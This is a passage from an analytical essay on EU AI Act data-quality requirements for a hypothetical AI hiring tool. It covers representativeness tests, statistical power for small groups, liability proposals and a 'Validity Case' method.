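A requirement that applies at one date is easier to check than one that must still be met as the population changes. In *How Data-Related AI Research can Support Technical Solutions for Regulatory Compliance*, Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber treat the criteria as workable. They survey methods for five kinds of data problem and propose a workflow for meeting the Act's rules.

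Aviation has a more concrete model. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is preparing treat data as representative if the developer samples them from a distribution prescribed in advance. Goodness-of-fit tests then measure how far the data depart from that distribution.

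The example firm could run a test of this kind on the group shares in its 200 records. An even split would give 100 people from each group, but the file has 180 and 20. Squaring each difference, dividing it by the expected count and adding the results gives

$$\frac{(180-100)^2}{100}+\frac{(20-100)^2}{100}=128$$

Random samples from an evenly split pool would give a test statistic above 3.84 only one time in twenty. The file fails the test by a wide margin, and an inspector could establish this from the applications in minutes.

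The comparison with aviation has limits. Engineers can specify the range of conditions in which an aircraft system will operate, but no authority prescribes who should apply for a job, so the hiring vendor has to choose the distribution of applicants itself. The collision-avoidance work also tests one characteristic at a time, which would miss a dataset that has the right groups but the wrong relationship between group and success.

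Small groups cause another difficulty, because they may provide too little data to reject the hypothesis that a system is fair. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this the "no-power zone" and proposes setting the smallest detectable gap according to each group's size.

With 90 successes among 180 people from A, a standard test would find a significant difference only if 5 or fewer, or 15 or more, of the 20 people from B had succeeded. In fact 8 did, so a provider required to show that the outcomes match would fail for lack of evidence, as would an authority required to show that they don't. Because vendors of employment tools assess themselves, the uncertainty will usually favour the vendor. Narrowing the uncertainty in B's success rate to about 10 percentage points either way would take roughly 96 records, or about eight more years of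 hiring ten people a year from B at random.

Liza's objection about quantity is therefore partly right. But the static requirement forces a provider to examine its data, and the provider can discover that it has only 20 records for half of its applicants without an exact theory of how much data a neural network needs.

A static requirement also sets the baseline that every later check depends on. Without a dated record that group B sent half of the applications and that 50% of each staff group succeeded, nobody could tell in the fifth year that anything had changed. This is probably the strongest reason to keep the requirement, and it holds even if the data set soon goes out of date.

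### The case for replacing or supplementing it

Kretschmer and colleagues would replace much of the Act's system of advance duties with liability for harm. They argue that a rule that effectively demands perfect data can discourage investment, and that collecting new data and retraining may cost more than it benefits the company paying for it. Under their proposal, the developer is liable when the data go wrong for reasons unrelated to anyone's use of the tool, such as a change in the world. When the cause is how people use the tool or try to influence it, the deployer is liable if the system is deployed once, and both companies are liable if it is continuously updated.

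If a recession changed the example firm's applicants, the vendor would be responsible. The employer would be responsible for a loss of group B applicants that the tool caused if the model never changed, and both companies would be responsible if the vendor kept updating it. Both would therefore have a reason to investigate causes, whereas Article 10 gives them only a weak one. Kretschmer and colleagues also propose a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly, which the developer could not transfer to its customers by contract.

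However, liability works only if someone can prove harm. A person who stopped applying has no rejection to challenge, and an employee in the group with a score of 0.2 cannot see that training would have raised the group's success rate to 80%. An unconventional career isn't a protected ground, so the result may not even be unlawful. For hidden feedback, liability would therefore be useful alongside the data-quality requirement but would not replace it well.

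Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues more generally that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus mainly delayed its requirements. The complaint is partly justified for small vendors that must interpret "sufficiently" without official guidance. But postponing the requirement doesn't make it clearer, and much of the uncertainty comes from the lack of a stated population.

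Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that neither the size of a data set nor its demographic balance can establish that it is representative, because someone with knowledge of the field must explain why the evidence applies to the people concerned. As a supplement, they propose a "Validity Case", a document that sets out each claim behind a decision, the evidence for it, the uses it permits and the events that require a new assessment.

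They apply it to an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model works well on past hires, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is making three claims: that the forecast is accurate for applicants, that the score measures diligence, and that rejecting low scorers improves hiring. Results for past hires don't establish any of these claims. An assessor should make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, and should withhold approval for automatic rejection until there is evidence about the applicants and about the policy.

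This approach finds the fault in the staff tool that a check of the data would miss. The records support the claim that people with a score of 0.2 usually fail under the present arrangements, but not the claims that they would fail with training or that allocating training by score produces the best results. An assessor who asked for evidence of either of the unsupported claims would lead the employer towards an experiment, such as training some low scorers chosen at random.

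Mukundan and colleagues also want monitoring to cover feedback that changes who gets opportunities and whose outcomes enter later training data. If a material assumption fails, the institution would have to suspend the use that depends on it and reconsider past decisions. In the example, staff who missed training because of a low score could then seek a new assessment, which a new data set alone would not allow.

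The proposal is untested, and a small employer would struggle to produce the evidence alone. The vendor could supply part of it to all its clients, but Mukundan and colleagues say each employer must still justify its own use, and they warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. The proposal's constitutional argument rests on an Indian Supreme Court judgment on privacy, but the proposal also builds on Article 10(2)(d) of the EU AI Act, so a European authority could adopt the method without the constitutional argument.
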